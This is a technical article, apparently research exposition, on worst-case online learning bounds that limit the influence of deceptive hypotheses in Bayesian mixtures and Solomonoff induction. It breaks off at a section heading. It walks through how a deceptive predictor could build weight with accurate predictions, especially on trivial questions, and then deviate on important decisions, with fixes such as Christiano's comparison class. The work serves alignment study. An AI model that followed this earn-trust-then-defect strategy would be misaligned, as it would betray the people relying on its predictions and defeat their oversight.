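# Worst-case online learning bounds on the influence of deceptive hypotheses in Bayesian mixtures

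## Prediction with weighted hypotheses, and what makes one deceptive

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging the predictions of many hypotheses, weighting each by how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted since. Ray Solomonoff gave the idea its most general form in 1964 by letting the hypotheses range over everything a computer could compute, as Rathmanner and Hutter recount in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). AI safety researchers use the mixture to study the worry that so many hypotheses may include some that predict well for a long time and then go wrong at a moment that serves a goal of their own. Online learning theory, which proves guarantees for predictors that get feedback after every prediction, provides bounds on the damage such hypotheses can do.

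The underlying task is sequence prediction. A learner sees a string of symbols, gives a probability for each possible next symbol, sees which one comes, and repeats the process. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that most problems of learning from data can be put in this form. Forecasting tomorrow's weather is already a sequence prediction problem. To classify items, the learner sees a string in which each earlier item is followed by its label, and predicts the label that follows the latest item. Imitating a person works the same way, with a string that alternates between situations and the person's actions.

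A hypothesis here is any rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol after any history, whether or not it describes a mechanism. "This is a fair coin" is a hypothesis because it gives heads probability one half on every toss. A list of the exact order of a deck of cards is also a hypothesis, because it gives the next card listed probability one.

### Weights, likelihoods and the mixture

Before any data arrive, each hypothesis $\nu$ has a prior weight $w_\nu$, a share of belief greater than zero, and the shares add up to one. Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior weights. Multiply each prior weight by the likelihood, meaning the probability which that hypothesis gave to the data that actually came, and then divide by the total so that the shares again add up to one:

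$$w_\nu(x_{<t}) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(x_{<t})}$$

The symbol $x_{<t}$ stands for everything seen before round $t$. The likelihood of a whole string is the product of the probabilities for its symbols one by one, so the learner can apply the rule a symbol at a time. Its prediction for the next symbol is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions under the current weights. In the notation of Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*:

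$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

At no point does the learner have to decide which hypothesis is right.

A learner must predict each night whether a warehouse guard will lock the gate. It has three hypotheses. The first is the true hypothesis, the one that generates the data, and it gives probability one to "locks" every night. The second agrees with the first except on nights when a valuable shipment is in the yard, when it gives probability one to "leaves open". The third treats the guard as a coin toss. The prior weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The guard locks the gate on each of the first four nights, and the first valuable shipment arrives on the fourth.

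| | Probability the mixture gave to "locks" | Weight: always locks | Weight: locks unless there is a shipment | Weight: coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | – | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| After night 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After night 2 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| After night 3 | 9/10 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| After night 4 (shipment) | 1/2 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 |

On the first night the mixture gives "locks" a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. The guard locks up, so the coin-toss hypothesis's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and dividing by the total of 3/4 leaves all three hypotheses at 1/3. By the third night the probability of "locks" has risen to 9/10, but when the shipment comes the next night, it drops to 1/2. An automatic gate that drew its action at random from the mixture's probabilities would have had an even chance of being open that night. The second hypothesis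 contributes 4/9 to the probability of an open gate, and the coin toss contributes the remaining 1/18. After the guard locks up, Bayes' rule multiplies the second hypothesis's weight by zero, and it stays at zero from then on.

### Loss in bits

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was 0.

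Log loss is convenient here because Bayes' rule multiplies weights by probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. Each bit of loss halves a hypothesis's weight relative to a rival with no loss. The coin-toss hypothesis began with twice the weight of the true hypothesis and lost three bits in three nights, so it should end with 2 × 1/8 = 1/4 of the true hypothesis's weight, which matches the 1/9 and 4/9 in the table.

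The mixture's log loss over the four nights is about 0.42 + 0.26 + 0.15 + 1.00 = 1.83 bits, more than half of it from the night of the shipment. The true hypothesis lost nothing. The gap between their losses could not have exceeded two bits, however the second and third hypotheses behaved, because the true hypothesis began with a weight of 1/4 and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2. For hypotheses that are programs, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) expresses the same limit as the length of the program, and Li and Teng restate the classical result that the mixture's total squared error grows only with the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's prior weight.

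### The simplicity prior and realizability

Everything so far took the prior weights as given. Bayes' rule has nothing to offer on where they come from, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the Bayesian framework has no rigorous general method for choosing them. Their own answer, following Solomonoff, is the simplicity prior:

$$w_\nu \approx 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis. They present this weighting as a compromise between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the data, so every computable hypothesis gets some weight. Ockham preferred simple theories, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. (No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding one.) A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than its rival's therefore needs a log loss ten bits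 lower on the data to reach the same posterior weight.

The prior has known weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, see no clear criteria for choosing a language. The mixture over all programs is also uncomputable. They mention restricting it to programs that run in linear time as a slightly more practical option.

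The guarantees depend more on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class and has positive prior weight. Without it the argument fails, because a hypothesis with zero prior weight still has zero weight after every Bayesian update. When the learner imitates a person, the true hypothesis is that person's actual policy, the rule by which they pick actions. Cohen and colleagues assume that the class contains this policy, but they call the assumption infeasible in many realistic settings because some mismatch between a person and a computational model of that person will always remain.

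Michael Cohen's post on the same work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, treats this as a fairly minor problem because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) replies that an exact copy of a human brain would be one hypothesis among a vast number. Just 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different settings each would give $10^{100}$ hypotheses. This objection concerns how small the truth's weight is, not whether it is positive. If the prior were spread evenly over $10^{100}$ hypotheses, the truth would start about 332 bits down, which is a modest handicap for a guarantee that depends on the logarithm of the weight but a hopeless one for a guarantee that depends on the weight itself.

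### What makes a hypothesis deceptive

A deceptive hypothesis predicts well in order to gain posterior weight, then deviates when this serves a goal of its own. The second hypothesis about the guard behaves this way but lacks a motive. It would have one if its program worked out what a burglar would want the gate to do, including looking reliable until there is something worth stealing.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes one way a program could come to have goals. A short program might simulate a whole universe in which agents evolve and work out that a predictor elsewhere is running their universe as a hypothesis. They could then choose the program's output, predicting accurately at first and later making predictions that serve their own goals. The essay argues that such programs are likely to carry significant weight under the simplicity prior, while Cohen and Hutter (2025), in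 *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, find the stories behind such claims implausible.

Much of the literature approaches the subject from machine learning and uses the vocabulary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one used to train the model. A mesa-optimizer is deceptively aligned if it pursues the training objective only as a means to something else. Other writers speak of malign or treacherous hypotheses, sometimes more loosely. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, for example, counts any hypothesis with catastrophic output as malign, whether or not it contains an optimizer. The looser usage is enough for the mathematics,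 because Bayes' rule uses the probabilities a hypothesis assigns regardless of why it assigns them.

That is also the source of the trouble. Write $T$ for the true hypothesis and $D$ for the deceptive one, and divide one posterior weight by the other. The normalizing total cancels:

$$\frac{w_D(x_{<t})}{w_T(x_{<t})} = \frac{w_D}{w_T} \times \frac{D(x_{<t})}{T(x_{<t})}$$

As long as the deceptive hypothesis $D$ and the truth $T$ have given the same probability to everything seen so far, the last fraction equals one, and the ratio of their weights is the same as before any data. In the table, their columns stay identical for three nights, and both rise from 1/4 to 4/9 because $D$ gains as much weight relative to the coin toss as $T$ does. After a thousand quiet nights, the coin toss would have almost no weight and the other two would have about one half each. If $D$ had started with eight times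 the weight of $T$, it would still have eight times the weight on the night of the shipment. A learner using MAP prediction, which follows only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, would then have left the gate open with certainty.

So ordinary data, however plentiful, do not protect the learner. Only a disagreement can separate the two hypotheses, but the harm also comes from a disagreement, when the learner acts on it. The learner still has some protection because the deceptive hypothesis loses weight when it deviates from the truth. A smaller deviation loses less weight but also shifts the mixture less. The hypothesis in the example lost all its weight on one night. If it had instead given "locks" a probability of 1/4 on the fourth night, it would have lost two bits, keeping a quarter of its weight relative to the truth, and would have had some left for the next shipment.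 But the mixture would then have given "locks" a probability of 11/18 instead of 1/2.

### Online learning and the worst case

The deceptive hypothesis loses weight for a wrong prediction only if the learner is shown what the guard really did. In the online setting this happens every round: the learner predicts, gets feedback, updates its weights and predicts again, with no separate deployment phase in which learning has stopped. If its owners froze the learner after the third night, it would keep the deceptive hypothesis at 4/9 and give "leaves open" an even chance on every later shipment night, whereas the online learner makes that prediction only once.

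Cohen and colleagues give another reason for dropping the usual split between training and deployment. When a learner's outputs affect what it sees next, deployment can become so different from training that the old data are no longer relevant. Their imitator therefore never finishes training, though it asks for new data less and less often. It gets feedback only when the demonstrator acts, so the problem includes how often it has to ask the demonstrator to do so.

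A worst-case bound depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and requires no assumptions about the others. It is the same whether they err at random, all deviate on the same night, or wait ten years before deviating. Deception calls for this kind of guarantee because a low average error rate is reassuring if the errors fall at random, but an adversary may choose when they occur. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that rare errors can be catastrophic for a planner if an adversary selects them.

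Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay on using learned predictors safely, observes that one can often prove that a learner will make few mistakes in total, but that it is hard to say when they will come. This is a weakness of such guarantees, although for some tasks only the total matters. Cohen and colleagues contrast a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car. For the second program, one crash is a catastrophe, which here means an error that later feedback cannot repair. Similarly, in the warehouse example, the mixture's loss on the fourth night is exactly one bit, but the owner may lose the shipment.

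This leaves the questions of how much harm a deceptive hypothesis can do before the data remove it, and what must be given up to prevent even that harm. The obvious way to prevent it is for the learner to stop and ask the guard.

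## Solomonoff's and Hutter's bound on the errors of a mixture

If the true hypothesis is deterministic and has prior weight $w$, a mixture that gets feedback every round makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ wrong predictions in total, no matter how deceptive the other hypotheses are. If the true hypothesis is stochastic, a similar bound applies to the distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones.

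### When the truth leaves nothing to chance

Write $T$ for the true hypothesis, as before, and $\xi(x_{1:n})$ for the probability that the mixture gives in advance to the whole string of the first $n$ symbols. This probability is a weighted sum over all hypotheses. None of the terms is negative and one of them belongs to the truth, so

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w\,T(x_{1:n})$$

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) calls this property dominance and considers it the mixture's most important property. If the true hypothesis gives probability one to whatever happens, as "always locks" did for the guard, then $T(x_{1:n}) = 1$, and the mixture's probability for the actual string stays at or above $w$ however long the string gets.

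Suppose that all the rivals are deterministic too. Then $\xi(x_{1:n})$ is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that have made no mistake so far, which we call the surviving weight. Each round multiplies the surviving weight by the probability that the mixture gave to the observed symbol. The same argument works for probabilistic hypotheses if each one's prior weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the data.

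Let the learner announce the symbol with the highest mixture probability, and call it a majority error when a different symbol comes. That symbol had probability at most 1/2, because the announced one had at least as much. So every majority error at least halves the surviving weight, and after $M$ of them

$$w \le \xi(x_{1:n}) \le 2^{-M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$$

If the truth has prior weight $w = 2^{-30}$, a little less than one in a billion, then at most 1/1,024 of the total prior weight survives 10 errors, less than a millionth survives 20, and at most $2^{-30}$ survives 30, all of which belongs to the truth. A thirty-first error would have to remove some of the truth's weight, which is impossible because its predictions are always correct. The learner therefore makes at most 30 errors, however long it runs.

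No learner can improve on this bound in general. Hutter notes in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that for some classes the number of errors reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For example, let the hypotheses be all $2^{30}$ binary strings of length 30, with equal weights. Whichever symbol a learner predicts, half of the remaining strings continue with the other one. Choosing the other one every time produces a string on which the learner errs 30 times.

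A learner can also draw its answer at random from the mixture's probabilities, as the automatic gate did. If the right symbol has probability $p$, this learner errs with probability $1-p$, which is at most $\ln(1/p)$. The sum of $\ln(1/p)$ over all rounds is at most $\ln(1/w)$, so the expected number of errors is too, which is about 20.8 for $w = 2^{-30}$. For the same $w$, this bound on the sum also means that the mixture can give wrong answers a combined probability of 10% or more in at most 197 rounds, and of 1% or more in at most 2,069.

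The argument also applies from any round onward, with the current posterior weights in place of the prior weights. After the third night in the warehouse, the truth had weight 4/9, which bounds the number of further errors by $\log_2(9/4) \approx 1.17$, so at most one more was possible. After the fourth night, its weight was 8/9, and no further errors were possible. The owner cannot use this as a safety test, because the owner does not know which hypothesis is true.

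For the simplicity prior, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) bounds future errors by the number of further bits needed to describe the truth to someone who already has the data, plus a small term for the length of the data. The paper shows how loose the original bound can be with the example of a sequence that repeats one random-looking 512-by-512-pixel image in 24-bit colour. The program for this sequence has to contain the image, which is about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound allows millions of errors, even though any reasonable predictor would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times.

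### When the truth involves chance

If the guard locks the gate with probability 0.9 each night, even someone who knows this will be wrong one night in ten, and the number of errors has no finite limit. The stochastic theorem therefore compares probabilities:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E} \sum_{a} \bigl( T(a \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a \mid x_{<t}) \bigr)^2 \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols $a$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over data that the truth generates.

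The proof goes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single round is

$$d_t = \sum_a T(a \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{T(a \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

This is the extra log loss that the mixture can expect to suffer in that round compared with the truth. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat, about 1.44 bits. Now add up the rounds. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of the round-by-round probabilities is the probability of the whole string. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and dominance does the rest:

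$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}\, d_t = \mathbf{E} \ln \frac{T(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

It remains to show that the squared differences in a round add up to at most $d_t$. With two symbols, if the truth gives one of them probability $y$ and the mixture gives it $z$, the squared differences add up to $2(y-z)^2$, and a standard inequality shows that the KL divergence is at least this large. Hutter reduces larger alphabets to this case by putting the symbols to which the mixture gives too little probability in one group and the rest in another. Within a group all the differences have the same sign, so their squares add up to at most the square of their sum. The total over both groups is then at most $2(y-z)^2$, where $y$ and $z$ are now the probabilities that the truth and the mixture give to one of the groups. Merging symbols into groups never raises the KL divergence, so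 by the two-symbol inequality this total is at most $d_t$.

The other hypotheses appear nowhere in this argument except as terms that are not negative. That is why it holds for deceptive ones.

For $w = 2^{-30}$ the limit is again 20.8. With two symbols, a round in which the mixture is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 1,040, compared with 197 when the truth was deterministic. The limits of 20.8 and 1,040 apply to averages over the random data, but a single run is unlikely to exceed them by much. Hutter reports that if the differences are measured by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, the total exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by $c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$, which is less than 1% for $c = 10$.

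Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends the theorem to mild failures of realizability, where the class lacks the truth but contains a close approximation with weight $w$. If the approximation's total KL divergence from the truth never exceeds $c$, the bound becomes $\ln(1/w) + c$. This helps a little when a computational model of a person doesn't match the person exactly, but $c$ is a total over all rounds. A model that diverges by 0.01 nats per round accumulates 100 nats over 10,000 rounds.

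### From squared error to mistakes and losses

Solomonoff published the first theorem of this kind in 1978, for binary strings and the universal mixture over programs. *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives the bound on the expected total squared error as $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln C$, where $C$ is the constant with which the mixture dominates the true distribution. The factor of one half arises because this version counts the squared difference for only one of the two symbols.

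A limit on squared error does not by itself limit the number of mistakes. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the reason. Suppose that a predictor who knows the truth errs in round $n$ with a probability of about $1/n^2$, and the mixture with a probability of about $1/n$. The squared differences have a finite sum, and so do the informed predictor's errors, but the mixture's expected errors grow without limit. Hutter proved that this cannot happen. Let $E_T$ be the expected number of errors of someone who knows $T$ and always announces the likeliest symbol, and $E_\xi$ the number for the mixture's majority prediction. Then

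$$E_\xi - E_T \le H + \sqrt{4 E_T H + H^2}, \qquad H \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

If the truth is deterministic, $E_T$ is zero and the right-hand side is $2H$. For $w = 2^{-30}$ that is 41.6, somewhat looser than the bound of 30 from the halving argument. For the same $w$, if the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors, the mixture makes at most about 310 more, and if the informed predictor makes a million, the mixture makes at most about 9,100 more, an increase of less than 1%.

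So the absolute number of extra errors can keep growing when the truth is noisy, because deceptive hypotheses can then flip predictions with little divergence. Suppose the true probabilities are $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, with $x$ small. Moving the mixture to even probabilities, where its prediction can flip, takes a divergence of only about $x^2/2$ nats, and the flip adds $x$ to the expected errors. A smaller $x$ therefore gives more extra errors per nat. If the deceptive hypotheses spread $H$ nats evenly over $n$ such predictions, they cause about $\sqrt{2Hn}$ extra errors, which is as many as the square-root term allows when the informed predictor is wrong about half the time. But the informed predictor would have gotten these predictions wrong nearly as often.

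Noise also changes how the learner should answer. In Hutter's example, a dealer throws one of two dice each round, choosing between them by a fixed rule that the player does not know. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has the colours reversed. The player stakes \$3 and gets \$5 back for naming the right colour. A player who knew the rule and always named the likelier colour would be wrong a third of the time and earn 33 cents a round on average. If the same player instead drew guesses at random in proportion to the probabilities, they would be wrong four times in nine and lose 22 cents a round, even though drawing at random gave the better guarantee when the truth was deterministic. A mixture that names the likelier colour has a positive expected profit after at most roughly $330 \ln(1/w)$ rounds, or about 6,900 for $w = 2^{-30}$.

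Not all mistakes are equally bad, so Hutter extended the result to any bounded loss. Let each combination of action and outcome carry a loss between 0 and 1, and let the learner choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. If $L_\xi$ is its total expected loss and $L_T$ that of someone who knows the truth, then, as Hutter shows,

$$\sqrt{L_\xi} \le \sqrt{L_T} + \sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$$

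This theorem assumes that actions do not affect the data. Hutter gave the example of a forecaster whose decision to take an umbrella has no influence on the weather. He noted that loss bounds had yet to be proved for agents that do influence what they see next.

Larger alphabets needed a separate proof. Coding each symbol as a block of bits does not reduce them to the binary case, because the learner would have to predict the whole block before seeing its first bit. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* extends the limit to classification and regression. It gives the same $\ln(1/w)$ in Hellinger distance for any sequence of inputs, so an adversary can choose the inputs without raising the limit, as long as the learner sees the outputs.

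### Whose prior weight counts

The weight in the formulas is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, so the results do not show that the damage is small whenever the deceptive hypotheses have little prior weight.

The weight $v$ of a deceptive hypothesis $D$ does limit how many errors $D$ can cause alone. At the start, $D$ is $v/w$ times as heavy as the truth, and each bit it loses relative to the truth halves this ratio. After $\log_2(v/w)$ bits, the two have equal weight. With $v = 2^{-20}$ and $w = 2^{-30}$, $D$ starts 1,024 times as heavy and can lose 10 bits before it becomes lighter than the truth. If no other hypothesis adds weight to its wrong predictions, $D$ loses at least one bit with each majority error, so it can cause at most ten such errors. A deceptive hypothesis that starts out lighter than the truth cannot cause any by itself.

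The total can be higher than this because many deceptive hypotheses can deviate at different times. Suppose early data have left $2^{20}$ hypotheses with equal weights, one of which is the truth. Each of the others could at most tie with the truth on its own. But together, half of the group could wrongly predict an open gate at the first shipment, half of the remainder at the second, and so on. If the learner breaks every tie the wrong way, it errs at 20 shipments in a row, until only the truth is left.

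Dividing the prior weight of one of those million hypotheses by a thousand would change almost nothing, whereas doubling the truth's prior weight lowers the limit by one error. $w$ can also include the weight of every hypothesis that agrees with the truth on all the questions that come up. Taking weight away from deceptive hypotheses therefore improves the bound only if that weight goes to the truth or to hypotheses that agree with it on those questions.

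### Following only the leading hypothesis

All of this depends on averaging. MAP prediction can make a number of errors on the order of $1/w$ instead of its logarithm. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove this with a class in which the rivals fail one after another. (MDL stands for minimum description length, another name for much the same method.)

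A warehouse version with four hypotheses shows the mechanism. The true hypothesis is that the guard always locks the gate. The first rival predicts an open gate from night 1 on, the second from night 2 and the third from night 3. The weights are almost equal, but they decrease slightly from the first rival to the third, and the true hypothesis has the smallest weight.

| Night | Hypotheses left | MAP prediction follows | It predicts | Mixture's probability of "locks" (about) |
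|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | first rival | open | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3 | second rival | open | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | third rival | open | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | the truth | locks | 1 |

MAP prediction is wrong three nights in a row, while the mixture's majority prediction is wrong only on the third night. With $N$ hypotheses arranged in this way, MAP prediction makes $N-1$ errors, which is more than a billion for $N = 2^{30}$, and the majority prediction still makes one. Each round of feedback removes only one rival here, and MAP prediction then follows the next one. In the mixture, the rivals that have not yet failed add their weight to the correct prediction.

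Poland and Hutter give an example with equal weights and a variant that scores each possible next symbol by the best single hypothesis for it. This variant predicts with probability 1/2 for $N-1$ rounds, so its total squared error is $(N-1)/2$. They also prove that its total squared error never exceeds $1/w + \ln(1/w)$, so the example is as bad as possible up to a constant factor. A bound this large is useless for the $10^{100}$ brain models in the earlier objection.

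MAP prediction does not always do this badly. Poland and Hutter give another class in which the truth is a fair coin and the rivals are coins with a heads probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The total squared error is again on the order of $1/w$, but it accumulates in tiny amounts over an enormously long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. Later results they cite guarantee such mild behaviour when the data are independent draws from one distribution and the prior meets a further condition. These results are little help against deception, because a deceptive hypothesis's predictions depend on the date or on what has happened so far.

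The contrast matters because Poland and Hutter regard predicting with a single neural network, trained with suitable regularization, as an approximation to MAP prediction. Whether a trained network might behave more like a mixture is a separate question.

### Timing, cost and missing feedback

A bound on the total error does not show when the errors occur. Poland and Hutter warn that it does not even imply a rate at which the error shrinks, because the error need not shrink steadily. Chernov and colleagues add that the universal mixture is too general for any useful statement about its accuracy at a particular time.

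The errors can come late when the rival hypotheses fail in turn. Suppose $2^{30}$ such hypotheses have equal weights and a gate draws its action at random from the mixture. The expected number of errors over roughly a billion nights is about 20.4, close to the limit of 20.8, and about half of them fall in the last 40,000 nights. An inspector who watched the gate for the first half billion nights would expect to see less than one error.

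The halving argument also counts every error the same, however much harm it does. The version for general losses does weigh errors, but its bound scales with the largest possible loss. If the informed predictor loses nothing and the worst possible error results in one stolen shipment, then for $w = 2^{-30}$ the bound on the expected loss is 41.6 shipments, which is little use to an owner who cannot tolerate losing even one.

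Finally, the limits cover only predictions whose outcomes the learner sees. If the owner reads the gate's log only once a month, a hypothesis can be wrong thirty nights in a row before it loses any weight. Hutter mentions delayed feedback as a possible extension. With no feedback at all, no such limit holds, because a hypothesis can be wrong any number of times without losing weight.

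## A predictor that earns trust on easy questions and spends it on important ones

A Bayesian mixture scores its hypotheses on all their predictions, most of which are unimportant. A hypothesis can gain weight on trivial questions and use that weight to influence the mixture's answers to the few important ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a predictor like this in a 2015 essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*. It predicts at least as well as any human overall, and it can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. It gains a point each time it gets the detail right, and loses a point by giving a completely wrong answer when people rely on it for an important decision. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, it can get every important decision wrong and still match a human's total score.

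### The account in bits

Log loss measures these points in bits. Suppose the warehouse guard turns the key with the left or the right hand, in a pattern that no person has noticed. A human forecaster gives each hand a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit a night. The deceptive hypothesis $D$ predicts the hand with certainty and loses nothing. The human is also sure that the guard will lock the gate. $D$ makes the same prediction, except on the one night in thirty when a valuable shipment is in the yard. On that night it gives "locks" a probability of 1/1,024, and when the guard locks up as usual, $D$ loses ten bits. The true hypothesis $T$ predicts both the hand and the gate correctly.

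| Bits lost in one month | $T$ | Human | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hand, 30 nights | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Gate, 29 ordinary nights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, shipment night | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | 30 | 10 |

$D$ is badly wrong at every shipment, yet it gains 20 bits on the human each month, which multiplies its weight relative to the human's by about a million. It loses 10 bits a month relative to $T$.

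$D$ doesn't need perfect knowledge of the hands. If it predicts them with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, it gains about 0.53 bits a night on the human, enough to make up for a ten-bit mistake every 19 nights. Smaller mistakes may be enough. Once $D$ has nearly all the weight, it can flip the mixture's majority prediction by giving "locks" a probability slightly below 1/2, which loses it little more than one bit.

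### When the truth is in the class

If the mixture contains $T$, predicting the hands gives $D$ no advantage, because $T$ predicts them too. $D$ might still gain on $T$ by luck when the data involve chance. For example, suppose the guard locks the gate with probability 0.9 and $D$ predicts 0.95. $D$ gains 0.08 bits on $T$ on most nights but loses one bit whenever the gate stays open, so it loses 0.03 bits a night on average.

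No choice of probabilities does better than break even. The factor by which $D$ gains on $T$ over a string $x$ is $D(x)/T(x)$, and its average over the data that $T$ generates is

$$\sum_{x:\,T(x)>0} T(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{T(x)} = \sum_{x:\,T(x)>0} D(x) \le 1$$

Ville's inequality, a standard result, then implies that $D$ has a probability of at most $2^{-k}$ of ever getting $k$ bits further ahead of $T$ than it was at the start. If $D$ starts ten bits ahead, its chance of ever gaining another ten is at most 1 in 1,024, however long it behaves well. The same bound applies to all the rivals combined, since their weighted average is itself a hypothesis. If $T$ has prior weight $2^{-30}$, they start about 30 bits ahead of it, the same 30 bits that limited the majority errors earlier.

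### When the benchmark is only human

Christiano's essay starts from a weaker assumption. An online guarantee, in his sense, means that on any sequence the predictor's total score will be close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, such as all the strategies a living human could carry out. The gap between the two scores is called the regret. In prediction, the learner sees after each round how every member of the class would have done, so the regret is roughly the logarithm of the size of the class, or 20 bits for a million strategies. If the learner has to try a strategy to find out how well it does, the regret is generally proportional to the size of the class.

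Now split the total log loss $L$ into a part from trivial questions and a part from important ones. A regret of at most $R$ then means

$$L_{\text{predictor}}^{\text{important}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{important}} \le R + \left(L_{\text{human}}^{\text{trivial}} - L_{\text{predictor}}^{\text{trivial}}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the predictor's surplus skill. In the warehouse it grows by 30 bits a month, so after ten years the guarantee would permit 360 ten-bit mistakes about the gate, even though there have been only 120 shipments. A regret of 20 bits would permit two more mistakes.

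A mixture that includes the human forecaster but not the truth has this weakness. The owner cares only about the gate, and the human is always right about it. The human still loses nearly all posterior weight, because the weights reflect performance on all the questions.

### Comparing the predictor with its own modifications

Christiano thought this was a very unnatural way for a predictor to behave. A person could easily do better than the predictor by trusting it on trivial details and using ordinary human judgment for important decisions. His fix is to add such combinations to the comparison class, which then contains simple modifications of the predictor itself, such as every strategy a human could carry out while consulting it.

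The combination of predictor and human has the same loss on trivial questions as the predictor alone, so the bracket disappears:

$$L_{\text{predictor}}^{\text{important}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{important}} \le R$$

With a regret of 50 bits, the predictor can make at most five ten-bit mistakes where the human would have been certain and right, no matter how many hands it predicts correctly. But the repair requires a simple rule for identifying important decisions. Christiano himself called the approach "unsatisfying", and it is awkwardly circular, because the predictor has to compete with a class that depends on the predictor's own predictions.

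*Online Learning 1* describes Jessica Taylor's idea for competing with experts that react to the learner's predictions, which is to look for a prediction that stays the same after they react. This works in simple cases. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one always predicts 0.9 while the other predicts half of whatever the learner predicts. If the learner predicts 0.6, the second expert predicts 0.3, and the average is again 0.6. The learner's prediction is still a weighted average of the experts' predictions, so the dominance argument applies and the regret against each expert is at most the logarithm of one over its weight. But a stable prediction may not exist if an expert's predictions change discontinuously. For example, if the only expert predicts 1 when the learner's prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, no prediction stays the same.

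The problem is harder for Solomonoff's mixture, which is uncomputable, so no program in its class can compute its predictions. This hardly matters for a single deceptive program, because the class also contains a corrected copy that makes the same predictions about trivial details but follows the right rule on important questions. The copy is longer by only about $k$ bits, the length of the rule, and predicts the trivia equally well, so the deceptive program can never be more than about $k$ bits ahead of it. But a series of deceptive programs can each overtake the last by predicting the trivia better. To deal with all of them at once, the class would need a corrected copy of the whole mixture.

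Work on "selected bits" examines whether the mixture learns a rule that governs only some of the symbols when the rest follow no law. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that it does if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to one, but that without rescaling it can fail on very simple rules. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) establishes how fast it learns. Even if the right label is always 0, the total probability given to the wrong label has no fixed limit. For suitably chosen inputs, the total keeps growing a little more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, and each majority error adds at least 1/4 to that sum, so the number of majority errors is finite too. For general rules, however, the paper's bound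 on that number is exponential in the length of the rule's program. When the whole sequence is computable, the bound is only proportional to program length. The paper also proves a polynomial bound for classification rules that run within a fixed time limit.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a version of Christiano's repair, though for a predictor that nobody could build. It puts the corrected mixture into the class by letting hypotheses consult a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. Where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, as with the jumping expert, the oracle may answer at random. With this oracle, a hypothesis can look up the mixture's own forecasts and alter some of them. The paper proves that if the alteration takes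 $K$ bits to describe, the altered forecasts can beat the originals by at most $K$ bits plus a constant on any sequence. If the alteration applies only to important questions, it can gain only on those, so the bound there is again proportional to the length of the rule.

### Why a deceptive hypothesis might start ahead

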